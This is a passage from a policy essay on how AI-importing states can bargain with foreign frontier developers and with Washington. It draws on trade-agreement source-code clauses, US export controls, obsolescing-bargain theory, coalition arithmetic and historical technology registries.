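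Whether the agreement protects weights is a harder question. The agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result, and a developer could argue that a trained network fits this definition. But the clause protects an algorithm only if the source code expresses it. A model's source code is fairly short, and the program loads the weights from a separate file. The better reading is therefore that Article 19.16 does not cover weights. Developers may also hesitate to argue otherwise, because it suits them to say that "source code" in the EU's AI Act does not include weights.

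The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Chile, Mexico, Peru, Australia, Britain and Japan, has a narrower clause. Article 14.17 covers only "mass-market software", excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and does not mention algorithms. It allows governments to require changes to code so that software complies with the law. It has no express exception for regulators like the one in the USMCA, though the agreement's general exceptions might serve the same purpose.

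The clause protects software owned by someone in a member country, and the United States is not a member. Peru therefore has no obligation to OpenAI under Article 14.17 unless OpenAI moves ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a member country such as the United Kingdom or Singapore. The separate trade agreements that Peru, Colombia and Chile have with the United States are older than these clauses and don't include them.

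American policy has changed direction twice. In 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting source-code clauses in World Trade Organization talks, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The Trump administration then asked for more than the USMCA contains. Its reciprocal trade agreement with Malaysia, signed in October 2025, bars Malaysia from requiring American companies, as a condition of doing business, to transfer or give access to a technology, production process, source code or "other proprietary knowledge". It also bars Malaysia from requiring them to use or favour a particular technology.

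That wording would have outlawed much of what Brazil's INPI did in the 1970s, such as making suppliers transfer know-how permanently. It plainly covers model weights. It might also cover the developer's private testing methods, which would let a company refuse to hand over parts of a safety record. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had brought Malaysia and others to negotiate, so partners have less reason to keep such promises than when they signed, though Washington can still use other tariff laws.

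| Clause | Safety information | Evaluation access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Not blocked | Not blocked; source code only for a specific inquiry | Probably not blocked, though a developer could argue the point |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked; American-owned software falls outside the clause |
| US–Malaysia, 2025 | Mostly not blocked; private test methods in doubt | Queries probably safe; access to internals open to challenge | Blocked as a condition of doing business |

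The USMCA and CPTPP clauses do not apply to government purchases. A Mexican health ministry buying a model for its hospitals could therefore ask for source code, or even a deposited copy of the weights, in the contract. The developer could decline and lose the sale. The Mexican government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator of the whole market. The reverse was true in 1974, when the registry could refuse a contract between two private firms.

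### Brazil and Section 301

Brazil has no agreement with the United States that contains a source-code clause, but the United States can still threaten tariffs under Section 301, as it did in the 1980s over computers.

On 15 July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil covering digital trade and electronic payments, preferential tariffs, anti-corruption enforcement, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. The digital complaints concerned Brazilian orders against American social media companies, limits on sending personal data abroad, and official support for Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank runs. The list did not include AI safety rules, but an investigation broad enough to include both ethanol and court orders could easily include an AI law. Brazil's Senate had approved an AI bill seven months earlier.

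The three demands carry different risks under Section 301. A duty to file incident reports resembles laws in California and a demand by Trump's own task force, so American officials would look inconsistent if they called it unreasonable. A duty to submit to tests by a foreign state is easier to attack, and a duty to hand over model weights is easier still. American officials would see a capability term that favoured Brazilian models in public offices as much like the old market reserve. But the statute leaves the judgement to the Trade Representative, so an importing state cannot be sure that even a modest rule is safe.

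### When Washington wanted the sale

In 1974, an official in Bogotá who persuaded an American licensor to drop an export ban could expect the deal to go ahead. The US government disliked Latin American controls on royalties and ownership and complained that they demanded too much of American companies, but it seldom forbade those companies to sell. Washington and its allies did restrict computers, chips and machine tools, according to Chicago Policy Review, but they were targeting the Soviet bloc and had no interest in restricting formulas for paint or aspirin.

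Nuclear power was the main exception in Latin America. In 1974 the American authorities stopped guaranteeing fuel for reactors that Brazil planned to build. The next year Brazil agreed to buy reactors and fuel-making technology from West Germany. The Carter administration tried to block the sale in 1977 and failed, although Brazil had to accept international inspections. Brazil could turn to another supplier because West Germany had the technology and its government was willing to defy Washington.

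A state looking for another supplier of frontier AI has fewer to choose from. The best closed models all come from American companies, and the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. China's draft export rules would let Beijing decide which models Chinese companies may install abroad, so a state that switched from American to Chinese suppliers would still face an exporting state's veto.

### When the developer agrees and Washington does not

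Suppose Chile requires frontier developers to let its testers examine a model with the safeguards off, and Anthropic agrees. The US Commerce Department then sends a letter forbidding it. Chile can fine the company, but breaking American export law can mean up to 20 years in prison for the people responsible. Anthropic will therefore obey the Commerce Department and either pay Chile's fine or leave the Chilean market, even though it was willing to give the testers access.

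A better rule would excuse a developer that a government had legally prevented from complying, provided the developer showed the order to the regulator, applied for a licence and told its customers what it could not do. The excuse should not cover requests. No law obliged OpenAI and Anthropic to do as the White House asked in September, so this rule would have left them in breach. Developers would strongly resist it, with good reason, because in June a refused request became an order.

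Demands for safety information are the hardest for Washington to block. A company can write a risk report without giving any foreigner access to the model, and once the regulator has the report, nobody can cut off its access. The report will have gaps, though, and they may include the most useful information. The National Security Agency's assessment of a model's hacking skills may be classified, and the EU's Code of Practice already allows a developer to redact what its home country's security law protects.

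Evaluation access is more exposed to the exporting state's veto. Under the Commerce Department's theory in June, a Chilean tester who sends a question to a server in Virginia is receiving an export. Testing at the developer's American offices does not avoid this, because the letter also covered foreign nationals in the United States. A state that depends on such tests should run them before its hospitals rely on the model and keep its own copy of the results.

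The veto also covers weights already held abroad, because American law applies to "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, as well as exports from the United States. An escrow company in Zurich would need an American licence to give Chile a key to deposited weights while a June-style letter was in force. The company might think American law didn't apply in Zurich, but it could lose access to American technology if Washington blacklisted it. An escrow contract that releases the weights after 30 days without service would have released nothing in June, because the controls lasted 18 days.

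A state can try to settle these questions with Washington in advance. Chicago Policy Review proposes a framework in which allies would learn what determines the level of capability they get, when the United States may restrict it, and what protects them from a sudden cut-off. In exchange, they would accept common security standards and report incidents. The June exemptions, in which the Commerce Department named particular organisations that could use Mythos, are one modest form this could take. Before a crisis, a government could ask the department to put a few foreign hospitals, grid operators and testing institutes on the next such list.

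The USMCA lets each member take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security, so Mexico could hardly have used the agreement to get Fable back. Mexico had promised not to demand source code, but the United States had not promised to keep supplying the software.

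## How much bargaining power importing states have

A developer will accept a country's terms if meeting them costs less than leaving. Leaving costs the profit it would have earned there, and perhaps more if a rival picks up its customers. A government can insist on its terms if its people could manage with another company's model or a free one. The side that would do better without a deal can usually hold out for more.

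A developer may have less to lose by leaving a country than its profit there suggests. Suppose it sells $30 million of AI services a year in Chile and spends $18 million on the chips and electricity to supply them, for a profit of $12 million. If chips are scarce and the same chips could earn $10 million in profit elsewhere, leaving Chile would cost the developer only $2 million a year, so a safety rule that cost $3 million a year to meet would drive it out. If it had spare chips, it would accept a rule costing almost $12 million a year. The shortages that let suppliers ration AI therefore also weaken a government that wants to set conditions.

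Competition between suppliers helps the government. The Andean board argued in a study for UNCTAD that companies often sold technology to a country because another supplier would take the market if they did not. A developer that leaves Chile loses $30 million of customers to a competitor, and some will never come back.

### The mine and the subscription

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts to the host government after a foreign company invests. He called the result an obsolescing bargain, because the original terms do not last. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a mine that then earns $30 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company needs $10 million a year to recover its money, so it will not build the mine if the tax is above $20 million a year. Once the mine exists, the company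 is better off paying $29 million a year than abandoning it. The government can therefore raise the tax, and its threat to replace the company becomes more believable as local engineers learn to run the mine.

*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews how well this prediction held up. It fitted the wave of mining and oil nationalisations in the early 1970s, but even there companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had already built alliances inside and outside the country, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

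Factories fitted the theory much less well. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Stephen Kobrin's study of 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries, found that bargaining power did explain the outcomes but did not tend to shift to the host over time. A manufacturer can keep a government dependent by holding its next product in reserve. In the Mexican car industry, according to research that Eden and colleagues cite, power shifted to the companies. The government was strongest when the car makers wanted to enter the country, and the companies gained the advantage once local suppliers and dealers depended on them.

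AI sold over the internet resembles the Mexican car industry, except that the supplier need not build a factory. A tax office that has connected one service to a foreign model might be able to switch to another for $100,000. Three years later it may have connected forty services, retrained its staff and thrown away the old forms, and switching might cost $5 million. Meanwhile the developer has built almost nothing in the country that officials could tax or seize. The original bargain still becomes obsolete, but power shifts to the developer rather than the government. An importing state should therefore settle its main terms, including how it can leave, before its offices depend on the service.

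A data centre partly restores the older pattern, since nobody can move the building or its power supply. But the developer may be renting space there from a cloud company, which would bear most of the loss. Frequent model releases also give the state some power back, because nobody depends on a new model yet. But they also help the developer, as new car models helped the manufacturers. A study of foreign companies in India between 1973 and 1985, which Eden and colleagues also describe, found that firms with more advanced technology were better at keeping their original terms in the long run.

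Vernon's theory has only two parties, the company and the host government. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'*, argues that bargaining now has two rounds. The governments of the home and host countries first agree on general rules, directly or through international bodies, and these rules then limit what the company and the host can agree to. After the American shutdown of June 2026, Ramamurti's model fits AI better than Vernon's, because a state in a strong position with Anthropic may still have little bargaining power with Washington.

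### Brussels, Canberra and La Paz

National output gives a rough idea of what each market is worth. The figures below assume that one developer's sales equal 0.05% of a country's output. That share is invented, and it is probably too high for the poorer countries, where fewer firms can pay for AI.

| Market | Output in 2024, roughly | Developer's yearly sales at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $19 trillion | $9.5 billion |
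| Latin America and the Caribbean | $7 trillion | $3.5 billion |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | $900 million |
| The five founding Andean countries | $1.2 trillion | $600 million |
| Bolivia | $50 billion | $25 million |

If a fifth of sales is profit, the developer earns $5 million a year in Bolivia and $1.9 billion in the EU. A rule that costs $10 million a year to meet would give it a reason to leave Bolivia but would only be a nuisance in the EU. The five countries that signed Decision 24 would together be a smaller market than Australia.

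On these assumptions, a developer would make $180 million of profit a year in Australia, which is enough to make it hire evaluators and report incidents on time. That may not be enough to make it accept the more ambitious part of the government's plan, which covers models still in development. If an Australian rule delayed a new model by a month everywhere, the developer would lose a month of the model's worldwide sales to keep a market that accounts for less than 2% of them. The data centre near Sydney gives the government some influence, particularly after construction, but Australia also wants that investment.

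Bolivia can still ask for things that cost the developer almost nothing, such as a copy of a report it has already written or a quick warning when an agent breaks into a Bolivian system. Refusing would gain the developer very little and make it look bad. New tests in Quechua would be harder to get, because few other customers want them. Bolivia would do better to pay for those tests or run them itself.

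### Products that Europe waited for

Even the EU has had to wait for some AI products. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but left out the EU. In June Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information on privacy, and Bard reached Europe in July. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025.

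Meta held back for longer. In June 2024 it postponed the launch of its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. It launched a reduced version in March 2025. Meta also excluded companies based in the EU from the licence for versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. It kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025.

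Apple's case is the clearest evidence that a rule caused a delay. In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to iPhones in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. Europeans could soon use the same features in English on a Mac, which the law did not cover, so translation does not fully explain the delay. The features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after American ones.

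All these disputes concerned privacy or competition, so they don't show how a developer would respond to a strict safety rule. Companies that dislike a law also have an interest in blaming it for delays that have several causes. But most of the waits lasted months, and the companies kept selling other products in Europe. Withholding something new puts pressure on a regulator because European users begin to complain, and it costs the company only sales it has not yet made.

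Italy got the changes it wanted from OpenAI by acting alone. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. These changes were inexpensive compared with losing the Italian market. The authority was also enforcing an EU-wide law, so OpenAI had to consider that other regulators might follow.

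### Five states and one demand

Several smaller states could try to get the same effect by acting together. Suppose five states, each worth 20 to a developer, all demand that outside experts test each new model before release. One test serves all five, so meeting the demand costs the developer 50 however many states ask.

| States that insist | What the developer loses by leaving them | Cost of the test | Developer's choice |
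|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 50 | Accept |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | Accept |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | Accept |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | Refuse |

Each state fails alone and all five succeed together. The group can lose two members and still win, but not three.

That spare margin also gives members a reason to leave. Suppose the test is worth 10 to each of the five states, and the developer offers a discount worth 4 to any state that drops the demand. If only one state takes the discount, it still gets a tested model, because the developer sells the same model everywhere, so it ends up with 14 instead of 10. But every state has the same incentive. If three take the discount, the developer refuses the test, leaving those three with 4 each and the other two with nothing.

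When exactly three states are left, none is tempted to leave, because each knows that the test depends on it and that it would get 4 instead of 10. Three states could therefore hold out indefinitely if they knew they were the last three. In practice, a government seldom knows what its partners have agreed in private, and each would rather be one of the two that left. Three states are also only just enough. If the developer could use its chips elsewhere, so that each state was worth only 15, three states would represent 45 and the group would need four.

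The developer can also offer more. It has to win over three states to break the group. If it pays each of them 11, slightly more than the test is worth to them, it spends 33 and avoids spending 50.

The states could prevent this with a most-favoured-customer clause, which extends any concession made to one state to all of them. Paying 11 to all five would cost 55, so the developer would save money by accepting the test. The clause works only if the developer has signed one with each state and the states can see one another's deals. It's also hard to apply to favours outside the contract. For example, a developer that opens an office in one capital can hardly open one in all five, and it can say that the office has nothing to do with the test.

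Another remedy is to keep some of the benefit for members. If 6 of the 10 comes from reading the full test results, which only members can see, and 4 comes from using a safer model, a state that leaves gets 4 plus the discount of 4. Its total of 8 is less than the 10 it would have by staying.

If one member were the EU, and worth 60 or more by itself, the others would get the safer model without bargaining. They would not get the file that the developer sends to Brussels, so a state that wants to know about risks to its own hospitals would still have a reason to bargain.

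### What the registries shared

In Article 48 of Decision 24, adopted in 1970, the Andean governments committed themselves to a permanent exchange of information on the investments and technology imports they had authorised. The stated aim was to increase their bargaining power, so that each could obtain terms "no less favourable" than any other member had negotiated in a similar case. The board described the exchange as a first step towards most-favoured-nation treatment in buying technology, and expected it to make it harder for suppliers to charge each country as much as its firms could be made to pay. But the article bound only governments, and no supplier had promised to give Ecuador the terms it gave Colombia. Chile's departure in 1976 also removed one of the larger sources of information.

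In March 1978 the heads of registries from about fifteen countries, including Mexico, India, Egypt and South Korea, met in Vienna and decided to pool their data. UNIDO's *Technological Information Exchange System (TIES)* (1980) reports that the resulting computer database already held about 4,000 contracts.

A registry could share totals by industry, each contract's non-financial terms, or all the terms, including the royalty rate. It received data at the same level it shared. This members-only remedy was a sensible answer to free riding, but it also let cautious registries share little, and only about half the members exchanged financial terms. The system excluded the contracts' technical secrets.

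Officials could also send questions to the other members. UNIDO's *Technological Information Exchange System (TIES)* (1982), a progress report, counts about 17 such requests. One concerned McDonald's franchises in Europe, and UNIDO admitted that it could not easily get information from rich countries. Malaysia got detailed advice, with help from other members, on renegotiating its contracts for car assembly plants. But UNIDO complained that registries that received royalty figures rarely told those who had sent them what the results were. Spain and Venezuela had sent no data in the latest round.

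The situation had not improved three years later. UNIDO's *TIES Progress Report* (1985) lists seven special requests, on subjects such as royalties for disc brakes and fees for managing hotels. Only Colombia, Egypt and Peru appear at the level that included money.

Pawelczyk (1989), an information specialist advising UNIDO, wrote that the exchange of individual contracts had "fallen into disuse" by July 1989. The original computer system no longer ran, partly because little data had arrived and partly because nobody had maintained the software. Members had concluded that contracts without their financial terms were not much use to them. Some also had reservations about comparing figures between countries, although that was the reason for collecting them. The royalty figures were estimates made when the contracts were approved, and many registries never learned what firms actually paid.

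The Andean countries had meanwhile set up their own information system, with separate projects on prices, investment and technology contracts. *Informe Misión TIES-ONUDI/SAIT-JUNAC a los Países Miembros del Pacto Andino*, by two of the system's officials, Osorio and Kayser, describes their visits to four of the national registries in December 1989. Venezuela's staff evaluated contracts by hand and used their computers as word processors. They said that applicants knew the rules and hardly ever submitted a forbidden clause. Colombia's registry was still receiving forbidden clauses after 19 years, and lawyers dominated its staff because of them. Shared records might have shown whether the same licensors were behaving differently in the two countries, but both registries were still discussing the software.

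Entering contracts into a database took staff time every six months, and most of the benefit went to other countries' negotiators. A registry with a backlog of its own contracts therefore had good reason to put off the data entry. Nobody appears to have sabotaged the exchange.

### What the safety institutes share

The closest modern equivalent is the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, none of them Latin American, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

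The members have worked together on testing methods. Their first joint exercise used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the score. A later exercise compared the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and another tried out tests for AI agents. A small state can reuse the questions from these exercises. The models' weights were already public, so the members were not pooling confidential information from developers.

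The more sensitive cooperation has been between pairs of countries. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. As among UNIDO's registries, a few members with something to trade share the details and the rest get the general findings.

The network has one advantage over Article 48, which is that its members have a reason to contribute even if nobody reciprocates. An institute that finds a better way to test a model benefits from it, whereas a Colombian official gained nothing directly by sharing a royalty rate with Ecuador.

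But the network does not bargain. Since the end of 2025 its name has referred to measurement, evaluation and science, and its joint exercises do not cover prices or conditions. It would also be an odd place to organise a common demand because the United States is a member, whereas the Andean Pact consisted entirely of buyers. Importing states that wanted to compare what they pay, what access they get and what they gave up in return would need a separate group, and they could learn from UNIDO's difficulties. A single form, filled in when a ministry signs a contract, would be easier to maintain than a large database. The form should record payments from the start.

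### Negotiate, certify or build

Leicht thinks that importing states should concentrate on buying well. Ordinary subscriptions are a poor basis for a national service, because young companies keep changing their prices and products and customers can enforce very little. Leicht argues that governments should instead sign long-term agreements with several developers that specify what the government will get and guarantee minimum terms for private firms. OpenAI's deals with individual countries are a step toward such agreements, but Leicht finds most of them too limited to supply a whole economy.

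The argument depends on how much harm comes from using a slightly weaker model. Leicht expects AI to make competition so close that small differences in ability decide which firms win, citing financial traders who pay enormous sums to save microseconds. Traders are an extreme case, and a furniture maker in Medellín is unlikely to fail because its rival's model is four months newer. Leicht acknowledges the uncertainty but argues that the chance of such close competition is large enough to justify paying for access.

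A government can sign a long agreement and still lose the service. Fable users lost access in June 2026. Leicht argues that importing states must build their own leverage, for instance in the parts of the AI supply chain they control, and negotiate jointly. The Netherlands can build such leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Bolivia's lithium gives it less leverage because other countries also sell lithium.

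*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes a much stricter approach. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if their regulation of AI met common standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries the chips and other inputs that AI developers need. The proposal draws partly on aviation. A United Nations agency audits how well states supervise their airlines, and if a country fails the American regulator's own assessment, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States.

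The proposal deals directly with the problem of the five states, because a country that drops out loses trade. It also puts the burden on the exporting state's government, which can inspect a laboratory in a way that no foreign ministry can. But the United States is both the main exporter and the largest market. If it stayed outside, the members would have to ban American software, and probably a growing share of other American goods, at great cost to themselves. The aviation rule works largely because foreign airlines want to fly to the United States. No group of importers has similar leverage over American developers unless it includes the EU.

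A group of, say, ten governments without the EU could start by requiring the same certificate for public contracts. They could do this without banning anything, and trade agreements generally leave them free to choose what they buy. Developers might even welcome a common standard. RUSI points out that each company now negotiates access with governments by itself, and that an agreed standard would give it a stronger basis for resisting political pressure from its home government.

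The remaining option is for importing states to build their own AI. RUSI expects the June cut-off to encourage more national projects. A group of British firms including BAE Systems and Babcock plans what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to expand Europe's computing capacity. The best argument for such projects is that a country with its own model can refuse bad terms.

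How much a country gains from building a national model depends on what it could have used anyway. If a foreign service is worth 100 to the country and a free open-weight model is worth 70, it can already refuse any terms that would reduce the service's value by more than 30. A national model worth 75 lowers that limit to 25. The government should compare the cost of the project with that gain of 5, plus whatever its engineers learn and whatever protection the model gives if developers stop releasing free ones. The protection may be the largest of these benefits. For a small language or an unusual legal system, the national model might also be worth considerably more than 75.

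Leicht's main objection is political. A failing national project "fails extraordinarily slowly", and ministers who have funded it will delay import deals and may push public offices to use it. Brazil's computer buyers faced a similar danger. Supporters can reply that governments also find it hard to leave a foreign supplier, and that a limited budget and a published yearly comparison with foreign models would expose failure sooner. Leicht would accept modest support on those lines if it does not displace imports.

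Governments can negotiate jointly without a treaty. Trade unions often arrange for their contracts at different companies to expire on the same day so that they can bargain together. Five governments could do the same by signing separate two-year agreements with the same developer, all ending in the same month. Each could still leave if it got a better offer, but the developer would face all five renewals at once.
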